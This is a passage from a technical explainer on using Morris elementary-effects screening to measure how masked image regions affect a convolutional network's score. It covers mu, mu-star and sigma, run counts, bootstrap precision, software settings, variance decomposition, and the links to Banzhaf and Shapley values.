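| D | show region 3 | 1110 | 5 | region 3: 5 − 2 = 3 |
| D | show region 4 | 1111 | 5 | region 4: 5 − 5 = 0 |
| D | hide region 2 | 1011 | 2 | region 2: 5 − 2 = 3 |
| D | hide region 1 | 0011 | 0 | region 1: 2 − 0 = 2 |

Twenty runs give sixteen effects, four for each region:

| Region | Effects in A, B, C, D | Mu | Mu-star | Sigma, dividing by *r* | Sigma, dividing by *r* − 1 |
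|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 3, 0, 0, 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Region 2 has an effect of 3 in trajectories C and D, where region 3 is visible when region 2 changes, and no effect in A and B, where region 3 is hidden. Region 1 has the same effect in every trajectory.

Region 1 ranks first by mu-star. *Analysis of three dimensional potential problems in non-homogeneous media* ranks inputs by √(sigma² + mu-star²), which is 2 for region 1 and 2.12 for regions 2 and 3, so region 1 comes last. This value increases with both the size and the variability of a region's effect. Since mu-star and sigma are meant to measure different things, it is better to report them separately and rank by mu-star.

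These four trajectories happen to give regions 2 and 3 the same values as an average over all contexts would, because each of the two is visible for half of the other's effects. A round trip guarantees this balance, while random trajectories don't. When trajectory A reaches 1111, the analyst can change the regions again in the same order and return to 0000 through 1011, 1001 and 0001. Region 2 then has a second effect of 3 and region 3 a second effect of 0, so both have a mu-star and a sigma of 1.5 after eight runs. For each region, every other region is visible during one of its two effects and hidden during the other. This balances pairs of regions but not larger combinations. The two effects also depend on each other, so a round trip counts as one observation when the analyst calculates the sampling error.

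### How many runs it takes

A trajectory through *k* regions needs *k* + 1 forward passes (runs of an image through the network), so *r* trajectories need *r*(*k* + 1). The table lists the number of forward passes needed for 20 trajectories on an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Regions | Number of regions | Forward passes, 20 trajectories | With separate pairs of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| squares of 32 by 32 pixels | 49 | 1,000 | 1,960 |
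| squares of 16 by 16 pixels | 196 | 3,940 | 7,840 |
| single pixels | 50,176 | 1,003,540 | 2,007,040 |

A simple test that covers each of the 49 squares once in the intact image takes 50 passes, and 20 trajectories take twenty times as many. This is still far fewer than Sobol indices need, for which Iooss and Lemaître give a typical figure of 10,000 runs for a single input. Testing single pixels would be possible with a million passes, but hiding one pixel barely changes a photograph, so most of the effects would be too small to mean anything.

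Recommendations for *r* vary. According to mogp-emulator, Morris used three and four trajectories in his own examples, while later authors mention 10 to 50, and fewer than 10 seems unwise with more than about ten inputs. Iooss and Lemaître cite a recommendation of 4 to 10, and UQpy gives 5 to 50. These figures come from a field where a single run can take minutes, as it did for the sulphur model of Campolongo and colleagues. A convolutional network can process many masked images in one batch, and the masks don't depend on earlier scores, so the analyst can prepare them all in advance. Two hundred trajectories through 49 regions need 10,000 passes, an ordinary workload for a graphics card, so there is little reason to stop at 10 trajectories for a single photograph.

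### From one image to many

So far, mu-star and sigma describe one photograph. To describe how a network treats a set of photographs, the analyst can compute the measures for each image and average them, or pool the effects from all images and compute the measures once.

If every image has the same number of trajectories, mu-star is the same whether we pool all the effects or average within each image first, because the average of averages over equal-sized groups is the overall average. But the absolute value of each effect has to be taken before any averaging. Averaging the signed effects within each image and then taking the absolute value gives the size of mu for that image, and it lets positive and negative effects cancel, which mu-star was designed to avoid.

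The choice matters a great deal for sigma, because a pooled sigma also includes differences between images. Summarising each image first is therefore the better default. The analyst should then average the squared sigmas (computed with *r* − 1) and take the square root at the end, because the sigma of a small sample tends to be too low even with that divisor, whereas its square does not. If pooling is necessary, each effect should keep its image label so that the two sources of spread can be separated later.

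Images also differ in how much their logits change. If hiding half of one photograph lowers the logit by 15 points and hiding half of another lowers it by 3, the first dominates any average. One remedy is to divide each image's effects by the difference between its fully visible and fully hidden scores, but this fails when the difference is close to zero. Another is to average ranks instead of values. Campolongo and colleagues had a similar problem with the five outputs of their sulphur model and solved it with Savage scores. The input in place *j* out of *k* gets a score of 1/*j* + 1/(*j* + 1) + … + 1/*k*, and the scores are then added up over the outputs or, for photographs, over the images. With four inputs, the places are worth 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25 points, so first place counts for far more than the others. Campolongo and colleagues used the totals to pick out the 14 least influential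 of their 56 inputs. A separate variance-based analysis confirmed that these 14 together accounted for less than 1 percent of the variance of every output.

Averaging by region only makes sense if a region means the same thing in every image. Fixed grid cells meet this condition when the images are aligned, as with portraits cropped to keep the eyes at the same height, centred handwritten digits, or frames from a stationary camera. In unaligned snapshots of dogs, the same cell may contain a muzzle in one picture and grass in the next. Its average mu-star then measures how much the network relies on that position in the frame, not the importance of a muzzle. This can still be useful to know if the dog is usually centred.

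Superpixel 12 of one photograph has nothing to do with superpixel 12 of another, so the analyst needs labels for the content to average a region's mu-star across images. Zeiler and Fergus did something similar when they covered the same facial parts in five dog photographs. With labelled parts, the average mu-star of "left eye" has a clear meaning even if the eye is in a different place each time. Without labels, the analyst can still compare summaries that do not name a region, such as the share of regions whose sigma exceeds their mu-star.

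If the aim is an average over images, it is usually better to add images than trajectories. The average's sampling error comes partly from the choice of images and partly from the choice of contexts. Adding images reduces both parts, while adding trajectories per image reduces only the second. With 2,000 trajectories in total, an analyst gets a more precise average from 400 images with 5 trajectories each than from 100 images with 20 each, although each image's mu-star is noisier. Reliable sigmas for individual images need more trajectories per image.

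### How precise the two numbers are

The worked example used an even split for convenience, with region 3 visible for exactly two of region 2's four effects. Four random trajectories produce that split with a probability of only 3/8. With probability 1/16, region 3 is hidden all four times, and region 2 has a mu-star and a sigma of 0, just like the irrelevant region 4. With the same probability, region 3 is visible all four times, and region 2 seems to add 3 points in every context, with a sigma of 0.

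The standard error of mu, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average over all contexts, is sigma/√*r*. If sigma is 1.5, the standard error is 0.75 with 4 trajectories, 0.34 with 20 and 0.15 with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many trajectories. The standard error of mu-star has the same formula, with the standard deviation of the absolute effects in place of sigma. The two standard errors are equal if all the effects have the same sign, and otherwise the standard error of mu-star is smaller.

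These formulas do not give the standard error of sigma. If the effects are normally distributed, it is about sigma/√(2(*r* − 1)), or 16 percent of sigma with 20 trajectories. The error is larger for a region whose effects are mostly zero and occasionally very large.

The bootstrap gives an interval for both mu-star and sigma without assuming a bell curve. From the *r* effects of a region, the analyst draws *r* at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then computes the measure from this new sample and repeats the procedure about a thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. For region 2 in the worked example, with effects of 0, 0, 3 and 3, the interval for sigma runs from 0 to 1.5.

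When random operations such as dropout (switching off units at random, normally only during training) are turned off, the network gives the same score whenever it gets the same image, apart from tiny rounding differences. With on/off masks and a fixed replacement, one effect of 0 and another of 3 therefore prove that the region's effect depends on its context. This interaction is not in doubt even if the interval for sigma reaches zero, because the interval concerns only how large sigma is over all contexts.

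If all of a region's sampled effects are 0, every bootstrap sample also contains only zeros, and the interval has no width. In the example of the car wheel split into quarters, each quarter has an effect in only one context out of eight. With 10 trajectories, there is a 26 percent chance that the sample includes no context where a given quarter has an effect, which gives that quarter a mu-star of exactly 0 and an interval from 0 to 0. The chance falls to 7 percent with 20 trajectories and to about 0.1 percent with 50. So a very narrow interval from a small sample is not good evidence that a region is irrelevant.

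Many analysts mainly want to know which regions rank highest, and this may take fewer runs than estimating precise values. Sarrazin, Pianosi and Wagener (2016), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of environmental models*, used the bootstrap to study how Morris's method and two others converged on three models of river catchments. The ranking of the inputs and the separation of influential inputs from the rest could converge before the values of the measures did.

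Close ranks are harder to get right. Campolongo and colleagues tested mu-star with 10 trajectories on a mathematical function with nine inputs in three groups. When each group contained one important input, the exact total sensitivities were 0.436, 0.429 and 0.393, but mu-star put the last two groups in the wrong order. Mu-star and total sensitivity are different quantities, so sampling error may not be the only cause, but 10 trajectories can't be relied on to resolve a gap that small.

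To check a ranking, the analyst can recompute it after every ten trajectories and see when the top places stop changing. A bootstrap gives a more definite result, for example that a region ranks in the top five in 93 percent of samples. Resampling whole trajectories is better than resampling each region's effects separately, because neighbouring steps share a run. One unusual score therefore changes the effects of two regions, and separate resampling would lose that connection.

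### What existing software returns

Several packages generate the masks and compute the measures, but none of those described here was written for images. The analyst supplies a function that takes a list of zeros and ones, builds the masked image, runs the network and returns the score.

For each input, SALib returns mu, mu-star, sigma and the half-width of a 95 percent bootstrap interval for mu-star, based on 100 resamples by default. For region 2 in the worked example, the half-width would be about 1.47, which gives an interval from 0.03 to 2.97. SALib doesn't return an interval for sigma or the individual effects, so an analyst who wants to bootstrap sigma has to compute the effects from the saved scores.

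Some of the library's settings need attention when the inputs are image regions:

- Each region should be a single input. If the analyst enters pixels as inputs and groups them into regions, the library returns no sigma for any group with more than one member.
- The number of levels should be 2, both when generating the masks and when analysing the scores. The default is 4. Someone who generates on/off masks but leaves the default in the analysis divides every effect by 2/3 instead of 1, so all the measures come out 50 percent too large.
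- The masks and scores must be ordinary floating-point numbers. Masks stored as integers cause an error, as do scores in the 16-bit format that many networks use to save memory.

The option to scale the effects is best left off. It is meant for comparing outputs with different units, and it multiplies each effect by the standard deviation of the input along the trajectory, divided by that of the output. For an on/off region, the input's standard deviation depends on when the region changed, and is larger for a change near the middle of the trajectory than for one at either end. The output's standard deviation depends on what the other regions did. In the worked example, scaling turns region 1's four effects of 2 into 0.44, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.41, so a region with a constant effect has a sigma well above zero.

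The `morris` function in the statistical language R, described in R Documentation's *Morris's Elementary Effects Screening Method*, returns the full table of effects, with one row per trajectory and one column per input. It prints the three measures but doesn't store them, so the analyst computes each one from the table with a line of code. The standard deviation in that code divides by *r* − 1. The function accepts several outputs per run, so the analyst can study the logits of many classes from the same forward passes. It can generate the masks first and take in the scores later, so the network can run in another program. If two trajectories are identical, it drops one. Duplicates can occur with four regions but practically never with 49.

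pyDOE3's *Sampling Designs* describes a function that only generates the trajectories. InterpretML's *Morris Sensitivity Analysis* uses SALib for its calculations, and its example uses a table of medical measurements rather than images. GEMSEO, a library for engineering design, also reports the smallest and largest effects and a relative sigma. For a network, these extremes show whether a region ever lowers the score and how much it can matter in the most favourable context.

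GEMSEO's documentation describes sigma as the standard deviation of the absolute differences, which is not Morris's definition. For effects of +3 and −3, this sigma would be 0 instead of 3. Running a package on a function with a known answer, such as 6*z*₁*z*₂ − 3*z*₁, quickly shows what it computes. The first input has an effect of +3 when the second is 1 and −3 when the second is 0. With a few hundred trajectories, its mu should be close to 0 and its mu-star and sigma close to 3. If sigma is 0, the package takes absolute values before computing the standard deviation, and if mu-star is 4.5, the number of levels is wrong.

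## What each number says about individual and joint contributions

With on/off masks, mu and sigma together divide the variance of the score exactly between what a region does alone and what it does in combination with other regions. Mu-star has no such exact meaning, but it always lies between two limits that do. These results hold for one image and a fixed replacement, with each region visible in half of the masks, independently of the others. They apply to the true values over all contexts, so estimates from a sample of contexts also have sampling error.

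### Writing the score as a sum of terms

Let *x* be 1 for a visible region and −1 for a hidden one. Every score over on/off masks is then the sum of a constant, one term for each region, and joint terms for sets of two or more regions:

score = *c*₀ + *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + … + *c*₁₂*x*₁*x*₂ + … + *c*₁₂₃*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + …

Each score has exactly one expansion of this form, a standard result that *Effects of Privacy-Inducing Noise on Welfare and Influence of Referendum Systems* (2022) uses to analyze voting. The expansion is a special case of functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) use functional ANOVA to sort methods of explaining models by which of these terms they count.

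For the invented face network, where the score is 10 with both eyes visible, 9.5 with one and 4 with none, the expansion is

score = 8.25 + 1.5*x*₁ + 1.5*x*₂ − 1.25*x*₁*x*₂.

The constant, 8.25, is the average score over the four masks. Each visible eye adds 1.5 to it and each hidden eye subtracts 1.5. The joint term is the interaction of ±1.25 that remains after fitting the best sum of separate contributions. Its coefficient is negative because the second eye adds less to the score once the first is visible.

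*Characterizing short-term stability for Boolean networks over any distribution of transfer functions* (2014) gives the formula for the coefficients. Each coefficient is the average, over all masks, of the score multiplied by the *x* of every region in the term. For the joint term of the eyes, this gives (10 − 9.5 − 9.5 + 4)/4 = −1.25. An image with 49 regions has about 563 trillion coefficients, too many to compute in full. Mu and sigma summarise the terms that contain a given region.

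### How mu and sigma divide the variance

Sobol indices measure how much of the output's variance involves a given input. The two main kinds are the first-order index, which measures the input's own contribution, and the total index, which also includes every interaction involving the input. Iooss and Lemaître define the first-order index by fixing the input at each of its values, averaging the output over everything else, and dividing the variance of those averages by the total variance. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, define the total index as the share of the variance left after subtracting everything the other inputs explain without this one.

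For on/off masks, both indices can be derived from mu and sigma using only the fact that a quantity with two equally likely values a distance *d* apart has variance *d*²/4.

1. Average the score over all masks that show the region and, separately, over all masks that hide it. The two averages differ by mu, so the first-order variance is mu²/4.
2. Now fix all the other regions. The score still takes two values, depending on whether the region is visible, and they differ by the elementary effect in that context. The variance in that context is therefore EE²/4. Averaging over all contexts gives the total variance. The mean of the squared effects is mu² + sigma², so the total variance is (mu² + sigma²)/4.
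3. The difference between the two is sigma²/4. This is the variance of all the joint terms that contain the region.

Dividing by the variance of the score over all masks, *V*, turns these variances into Sobol indices:

first-order index = mu²/(4*V*)

total index = (mu² + sigma²)/(4*V*)

interaction share = sigma²/(4*V*).

Published formulas agree with this derivation. According to Kucherenko and Iooss, an input's total variance is half the mean squared change in the output when that input gets a new random value. With on/off masks, the new value matches the old one half of the time, so the total variance is one quarter of the mean squared change from switching the input. *Towards a Proof of the Fourier–Entropy Conjecture?* (2019) calls this quantity the input's influence and defines it as the mean square of half the difference between the outputs with the input on and off. In the expansion,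 it equals the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that contain the input, a formula that *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures* (2020) describes as well known.

Each eye in the face network has a mu of 3 and a sigma of 2.5. Its first-order variance of 2.25 and the interaction variance of 1.5625 add up to a total variance of 3.8125. Dividing by the variance of the four scores, 6.0625, gives a first-order index of 0.37 and a total index of 0.63. The two first-order shares and the interaction share add up to 100 percent (37 + 37 + 26, rounded). The total indices add up to 126 percent because they count the interaction twice, once for each eye.

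Marichal and Mathonet (2010) show in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* that the sum of the first-order indices is the share of the variance that the best sum of separate contributions can explain. For the eyes this share is 74 percent, so an importance map with one number per eye leaves out about a quarter of the score's variance.

The sum of the total indices is the average number of regions in a term, with each non-constant term weighted by its variance. This average is exactly 1 if no regions interact, and it is 1.26 for the eyes. A much higher value for a photograph would mean that the network's score depends largely on joint terms. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) interprets the sum of the influences the same way and shows that this sum is never less than the variance.

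None of this takes extra forward passes. Each mask in a trajectory is uniformly random on its own, so the variance of all the saved scores estimates *V*. Sampling error, however, makes the square of an estimated mu too large by sigma²/*r* on average. With 49 regions, 20 trajectories and a sigma of 1.5 everywhere, this bias would add about 1.4 to the summed first-order variance even if every true mu were zero. Subtracting sigma²/*r* from each squared mu removes the bias, provided sigma is calculated with *r* − 1 in the denominator. The mean of the squared effects has no such bias, so the total variance needs no correction.

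A region is additive exactly when its sigma is zero. The third step of the derivation shows that sigma²/4 is a sum of squared coefficients, so sigma is zero only if every joint term that contains the region is zero. The score is then the region's own term plus some function of the other regions. Conversely, a region that adds a fixed amount to the score has the same effect in every context, so its sigma is zero. The other regions may still interact with each other, as regions 2 and 3 did in the worked example while region 1 always added 2 points.

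Kucherenko and Iooss object that Morris's method gives no information about main effects and cannot distinguish interactions between two inputs from interactions among many. The first objection is right for continuous inputs, where a curved response can have a large variance although its average slope is zero. It does not apply to on/off masks, because a region with only two states cannot have a curved response, and mu²/4 equals the variance of its main effect. The second objection does apply to masks. A sigma of 1 can come from one pair term with a coefficient of 0.5, from four pair terms with coefficients of 0.25, or from one term that involves ten regions.

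### Where mu-star fits in

Three simple scores show why mu-star is not a measure of first-order effects. In each score, *z* is 1 for a visible region and 0 for a hidden one, and all values are for region 1.

| Score | Effects of region 1 | Mu | Mu-star | Sigma | First-order variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *z*₁ | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2*z*₁*z*₂ | 0, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
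| 1 if exactly one region is visible, otherwise 0 | 1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

Mu-star is 1 in every row, although the region acts entirely by itself in the first row and has no first-order effect in the last, where its whole effect depends on the other region. An analyst could not tell these cases apart from mu-star alone.

Squaring the two limits on mu-star, the absolute value of mu and √(mu² + sigma²), and dividing by 4 gives

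first-order variance ≤ mu-star²/4 ≤ total variance.

The first two quantities are equal only if the region's effects never change sign, because taking absolute values then leaves the size of the average unchanged. The last two are equal only if all the effects have the same size. In the table, the score *z*₁ meets both conditions, 2*z*₁*z*₂ meets only the first, and the last score meets only the second.

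Mu-star measures the first-order effect of a region that always helps the score or always hurts it. *Effects of Privacy-Inducing Noise on Welfare and Influence of Referendum Systems* cites a similar result from voting theory. In yes/no votes where an additional vote in favour can never defeat a proposal, a voter's influence equals the coefficient of that voter's own term. A region of a photograph may not always affect the score in the same direction. In the experiment by Arbabzadah and colleagues, covering the eyes sometimes raised the happiness score. If a region helps in some contexts and hurts in others, its mu-star is larger than its first-order effect.

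In most cases mu-star is not a variance component. *On the sum of L1 influences* (2013) studies half of mu-star under the name L1 influence and notes that, unlike the influence based on squares, it cannot easily be expressed in terms of the coefficients. An analyst cannot split mu-star into a part for each joint term, as they can with the total variance.

The inequality above bears on the claim that mu-star approximates the total index. Kucherenko and Iooss point out that Campolongo and colleagues observed similar rankings but did not prove a link. For on/off masks, the inequality proves part of that link. If mu-star is zero, the total variance is also zero, and a large mu-star guarantees a large total variance. However, a small mu-star does not guarantee a small total variance. For example, a quarter of the car wheel that has an effect of 6 points in one context out of eight has a mu-star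 of 0.75. Its total variance is 1.125, eight times the lower bound of mu-star²/4, which is about 0.14.

Mu-star and total variance can also rank regions differently. In the worked example with four regions, region 1 ranks first by mu-star, but its total variance is 1, below the 1.125 of regions 2 and 3. Total variance squares the effects, which gives more weight to those that are large but occur only in some contexts. Mu-star is better for measuring how many points a region moves the score on average, and total variance is better for measuring the region's share of the score's variation.

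*A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) summarizes an input's sensitivity with the combined value √(mu-star² + sigma²), which reversed the order in the same way in the worked example. When a region's effects never change sign, this value equals twice the square root of the total variance. When they do change sign, it is larger than that, because mu-star already includes some of the variation that sigma measures. For the last score in the table, it is 1.41 instead of 1. Replacing mu-star with mu makes the formula exact for every region.

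### Needed together or redundant

The next table compares four ways a network might combine two regions. The additive score gives half a point for each visible region. AND gives one point only if both are visible, OR gives one point if at least one is visible, and exclusive-or gives one point if exactly one is visible. The two regions play the same role in each score, so their measures are the same.

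| | Additive | AND | OR | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with both hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score with one visible | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score with both visible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Effect when the other region is hidden | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect when the other region is visible | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Mu | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mu-star | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sigma | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
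| First-order index | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Total index | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

AND and OR have the same values in every row that summarises the effects, although they are opposite kinds of dependence. With AND, the network needs both regions, so losing either one removes all the evidence, whereas with OR either region is enough on its own. The coefficient of the joint term is +0.25 for AND and −0.25 for OR, but sigma depends on the square of this coefficient, so it is the same for both.

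The same ambiguity affects less extreme scores. Suppose a second face network gives 4 points with both eyes hidden, 4.5 with one visible and 10 with both. It needs both eyes to give a high score, while the first network scored nearly as high with one. Revealing an eye adds 0.5 points when the other eye is hidden and 5.5 when the other eye is visible. These effects are the reverse of the first network's, but mu, mu-star and sigma are again 3, 3 and 2.5.

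A short derivation shows that this always happens. If we swap the visible and hidden regions in every mask and reverse the sign of any score, each region's effect in a given context becomes its original effect in the opposite context, where every other region's state is switched. Uniform sampling makes both contexts equally likely, so the distribution of each region's effects stays the same. This change turns AND into OR, apart from a constant, so neither more trajectories nor a full histogram of the effects can distinguish the two. To tell them apart, the analyst needs to know which other regions were visible when each effect occurred. Tests of pairs of regions use this information.

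The interaction variance cannot be negative because the masks show and hide regions independently. When inputs depend on each other, a joint contribution to the variance can be negative. In a model that predicts California house prices, Fumagalli and colleagues found that latitude and longitude were each important but had a negative joint contribution, which they interpret as redundancy. By their theorem, a joint contribution cannot be negative if the inputs are independent, so this one reflects the correlation between the coordinates in the data as well as how the model uses them. Independent masks avoid mixing the two, but as a result sigma cannot be used to detect redundancy.

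Mu, mu-star and sigma don't determine even how many regions interact. Marichal and Mathonet discuss a majority vote among three players. If the players are image regions and the score is 1 when at least two are visible and 0 otherwise, each region has an effect of 1 when exactly one of the other two is visible and 0 otherwise. Mu, mu-star and sigma are then all 0.5, the same as for AND and OR with two regions. But the expansion of the majority vote has no pair terms, only a joint term containing all three regions, so an analyst who assumed from sigma that each region had one partner would be wrong.

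When one region is hidden, the majority vote becomes an AND of the other two, and when it is visible, the vote becomes an OR. Both of the other regions are needed in half of the contexts and either one is enough in the other half, so their pairwise interaction averages to zero. In a network that combines regions this way, two regions are redundant only when the third is visible.

### Three meanings of an individual contribution

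A region's "individual contribution" can mean what it adds to a blank image, in which every region is hidden. It can also mean what the full image loses when the region is hidden, or the average of the region's effects over many contexts. Fumagalli and colleagues call the first a pure effect, the second a full effect, and one such average, the Shapley value, a partial effect.

| Score | Added to a blank image | Removed from the full image | Averaged over uniform contexts (mu) |
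|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Face network, one eye | 5.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

All three meanings of a region's contribution agree if the region is additive. For other regions, it is unsafe to use the term without saying which meaning is intended. For AND, each region contributes nothing, everything or half, depending on the meaning. The mu of 0.5 is an average over one context in which the region has no effect and one in which it is necessary. Calling this average "the individual effect" would wrongly suggest that the region has an effect on its own.

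The grey square of Zeiler and Fergus measures the effect of removing a region from the full image, which understates the contribution of redundant regions such as the two eyes. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which compares methods that explain a model by hiding parts of its input, gives a similar warning about correlated features. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of different sizes, and only the larger squares produced maps that focused on the main subject. Redundancy is a plausible reason, because a small square leaves neighbouring parts of the subject visible, and these can make up for what it hides.

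Adding a region to a blank image has the opposite weakness, because it finds regions that are sufficient by themselves but misses those that matter only in combination with others. It is also an odd test for photographs, since a single 32 by 32 square surrounded by grey is unlike anything in the training data.

A contribution can even have a different sign depending on which meaning is used. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a language model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" and measured each word's effect on a sentiment score from −1 to 1. The word "but" lowered the score when it was the only word present. Removing it from the whole sentence also lowered the score, so its full effect was positive. The average in between was also positive, because "but" had strong positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable". Either sign correctly describes what "but" contributes,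 and an image region can likewise have effects of both signs.

For 49 regions, the two extreme measurements take only 100 forward passes: one for the blank image, one for the full image, 49 for images with a single region visible and 49 for images with a single region missing. They also help interpret a large sigma. If adding the region to the blank image raises the output a lot, but removing it from the full image lowers the output only a little, the region is probably redundant with others. The reverse pattern suggests that the region matters mainly in combination with others. These patterns are only hints, because each measurement covers one context out of 281 trillion, and replacing regions causes the most trouble in the blank image.

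### Banzhaf and Shapley values

The mean effect, mu, depends on how often each context occurs. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) explains that Morris's design gives every elementary effect of an input the same chance of selection. For uniform on/off masks, the resulting mean is exactly the Banzhaf value from game theory. The regions are the players, the visible regions form a coalition, and the score is what the coalition earns. A player's Banzhaf value is the average amount that the player adds to a coalition, with every coalition of the other players counted equally.

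The Shapley value is a different average. The players join one at a time in random order, and each gets credit for the change in the score on joining. For *k* regions, a context with *m* visible regions has the weight

1 / (*k* × number of ways to choose *m* regions from the other *k* − 1).

The Shapley value gives equal total weight to each possible number of visible regions, from 0 to *k* − 1. With 49 regions, contexts with 17 to 31 visible regions receive only about 31 percent of the weight, compared with about 97 percent under uniform masks. The Shapley value therefore gives nearly blank and nearly intact images much more weight than uniform masks do.

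For two regions, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are always equal. They can differ once three or more regions interact. Suppose a network gives one point only if three regions are all visible. For each region, the other two are both visible in one context out of four under uniform masks, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4. In a random order, a region adds the point only if it comes last, which happens one time in three, so its Shapley value is 1/3. If ten regions must all be visible, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/512 and a Shapley value of 1/10. When a network needs many small regions at once, the choice of contexts can therefore determine whether a region's value is substantial or too small to notice.

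Marichal and Mathonet connect the two averages through the probability *p* that each of the other regions is visible. For the three-way AND, a region's mean effect is *p*², because both other regions must be visible. At *p* = 1/2, this equals the Banzhaf value, 1/4. Averaging *p*² over all values of *p* from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, 1/3. Setting *p* to 0 gives the effect of adding the region to a blank image, and setting it to 1 gives the loss from removing the region from the full image. For an eye in the face network, the mean effect is 5.5 − 5*p*, which falls from 5.5 to 0.5 as *p* rises from 0 to 1.

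The variance formulas also change with *p*. The factor of 1/4 becomes *p*(1 − *p*), so for masks that show 80 percent of the regions, the first-order variance is 0.16 × mu² and the interaction variance is 0.16 × sigma². This follows from the same three steps as before, using the fact that a quantity that takes one value with probability *p* and another with probability 1 − *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*)*d*², where *d* is the difference between the two values.

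To estimate Shapley values, the analyst can start every trajectory with a blank image and reveal the regions in random order until the image is complete. This takes as many forward passes as Morris's trajectories. Sigma is still zero only for additive regions, because every context remains possible. But the states of the regions are no longer independent across the masks, so mu²/4 and sigma²/4 are not shares of the variance.

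The main advantage of the Shapley value is that the values of all the regions add up to the difference between the full and the blank score. In the three-way AND, each region's Shapley value is 1/3, so the three add up to the full score of 1, while the Banzhaf values add up to only 3/4. *Explaining by Removing* considers the Shapley value the most complete summary for this reason, though it acknowledges that the better choice may depend on the use. Mus from uniform masks are unsuitable for dividing a logit among the parts of a picture.

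Banzhaf values have a different property that is useful for images. If any two regions merge into one, the new region's mu is the sum of the two old ones, whatever their interactions. Each eye has a mu of 3, so a single region covering both has a mu of 6. The values of other regions may change after a merge, so this sum rule does not extend to merging three or more. The rule also fails for mu-star. In the exclusive-or score, each region has a mu-star of 1, but showing or hiding both together leaves the score at 0, so the merged region has a mu-star of 0.

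Two popular attribution methods, LIME and RISE, are closely related to mu. *Explaining by Removing* shows that LIME returns Banzhaf values if it weights all masks equally and applies no penalty to its linear model. LIME's number for a region is then that region's mu. RISE hides each region with probability 1/2 and averages the scores of the images in which a given region is visible. In the expansion, that average is the constant (the overall average score) plus the coefficient of the region's own term (mu/2). RISE therefore ranks regions by signed mu. Neither method would detect anything in an exclusive-or score, where mu is zero and mu-star is 1.

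Variance-based sensitivity analysis also uses Shapley effects, which differ from Shapley values. Shapley effects divide the variance of each joint term equally among the regions in it. With independent inputs, a region's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total indices, according to *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024), so it adds little when those two are close. For an eye in the face network, the first-order index is 0.37, the Shapley effect is 0.5 and the total index is 0.63. A Shapley effect is a share of the variance, so it can't be negative. The same eye's Shapley value is 3 points of score, and a region that lowers the score would have a negative Shapley value.

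## Reading a high or low sigma in a convolutional network

Analysts usually plot mu-star on the horizontal axis and sigma on the vertical axis, with one point per input. Inputs near the origin count as negligible. Inputs far to the right and close to the horizontal axis have large, steady effects and count as mainly additive. Inputs high above the horizontal axis respond non-linearly or interact with others. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* defines the same three groups by their elementary effects, which are zero everywhere for the first group, constant and non-zero for the second, and dependent on the value of at least one input for the third.

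The same review points out that Morris's method does not distinguish a non-linear response from an interaction. With on/off masks and a fixed replacement, each region has only two states, so its own response cannot be non-linear. Within one image, a non-zero sigma therefore always means interaction.

Interacting regions can have a large mu-star as well as a large sigma. In the invented face network, for example, each eye has a mu-star of 3 and a sigma of 2.5. UQpy's description of interacting inputs as having a small mu-star and a large sigma is therefore too narrow. A region has a small mu-star and a much larger sigma only if it has large effects in a few contexts and almost none in the rest.

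Sigma can be high because the effects change sign or because they differ in size. The mean of the squared effects equals mu² + sigma², and it also equals mu-star² plus the variance of the absolute effects. Therefore

sigma² = (mu-star² − mu²) + variance of the absolute effects.

The part in brackets is zero if the effects never change sign, and the variance is zero if they all have the same size. A region with effects of +3 and −3 has a mu-star of 3 and a sigma of 3, and the sigma comes entirely from the change in sign. A region with effects of 0 and 6 has the same mu-star and sigma, but its sigma comes entirely from the variation in size. The two regions are therefore at the same point on the plane, but mu is 0 for the first and 3 for the second.

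According to *Design of Experiments for Screening*, a large mu-star with a small mu is a sign of a non-linear effect. For an input like dyke height or drug dose, the output could rise and then fall as the input grows. For an on/off region, this pattern means that showing the region raises or lowers the score depending on the other regions.

Regions near the origin can still matter as a group. Suppose ten regions show the same texture and any one of them is enough to add a full point to the score. Hiding a region then changes the score only if the other nine are already hidden, which happens in one context out of 512. With 20 trajectories, a given region has a 96 percent chance of never showing an effect. All ten will probably look negligible, although hiding them all lowers the score by the whole point. A quick check is to hide all the apparently negligible regions together in the otherwise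 intact image. If the score changes a lot, some of them are redundant with one another or needed together.

### How the layers create interactions

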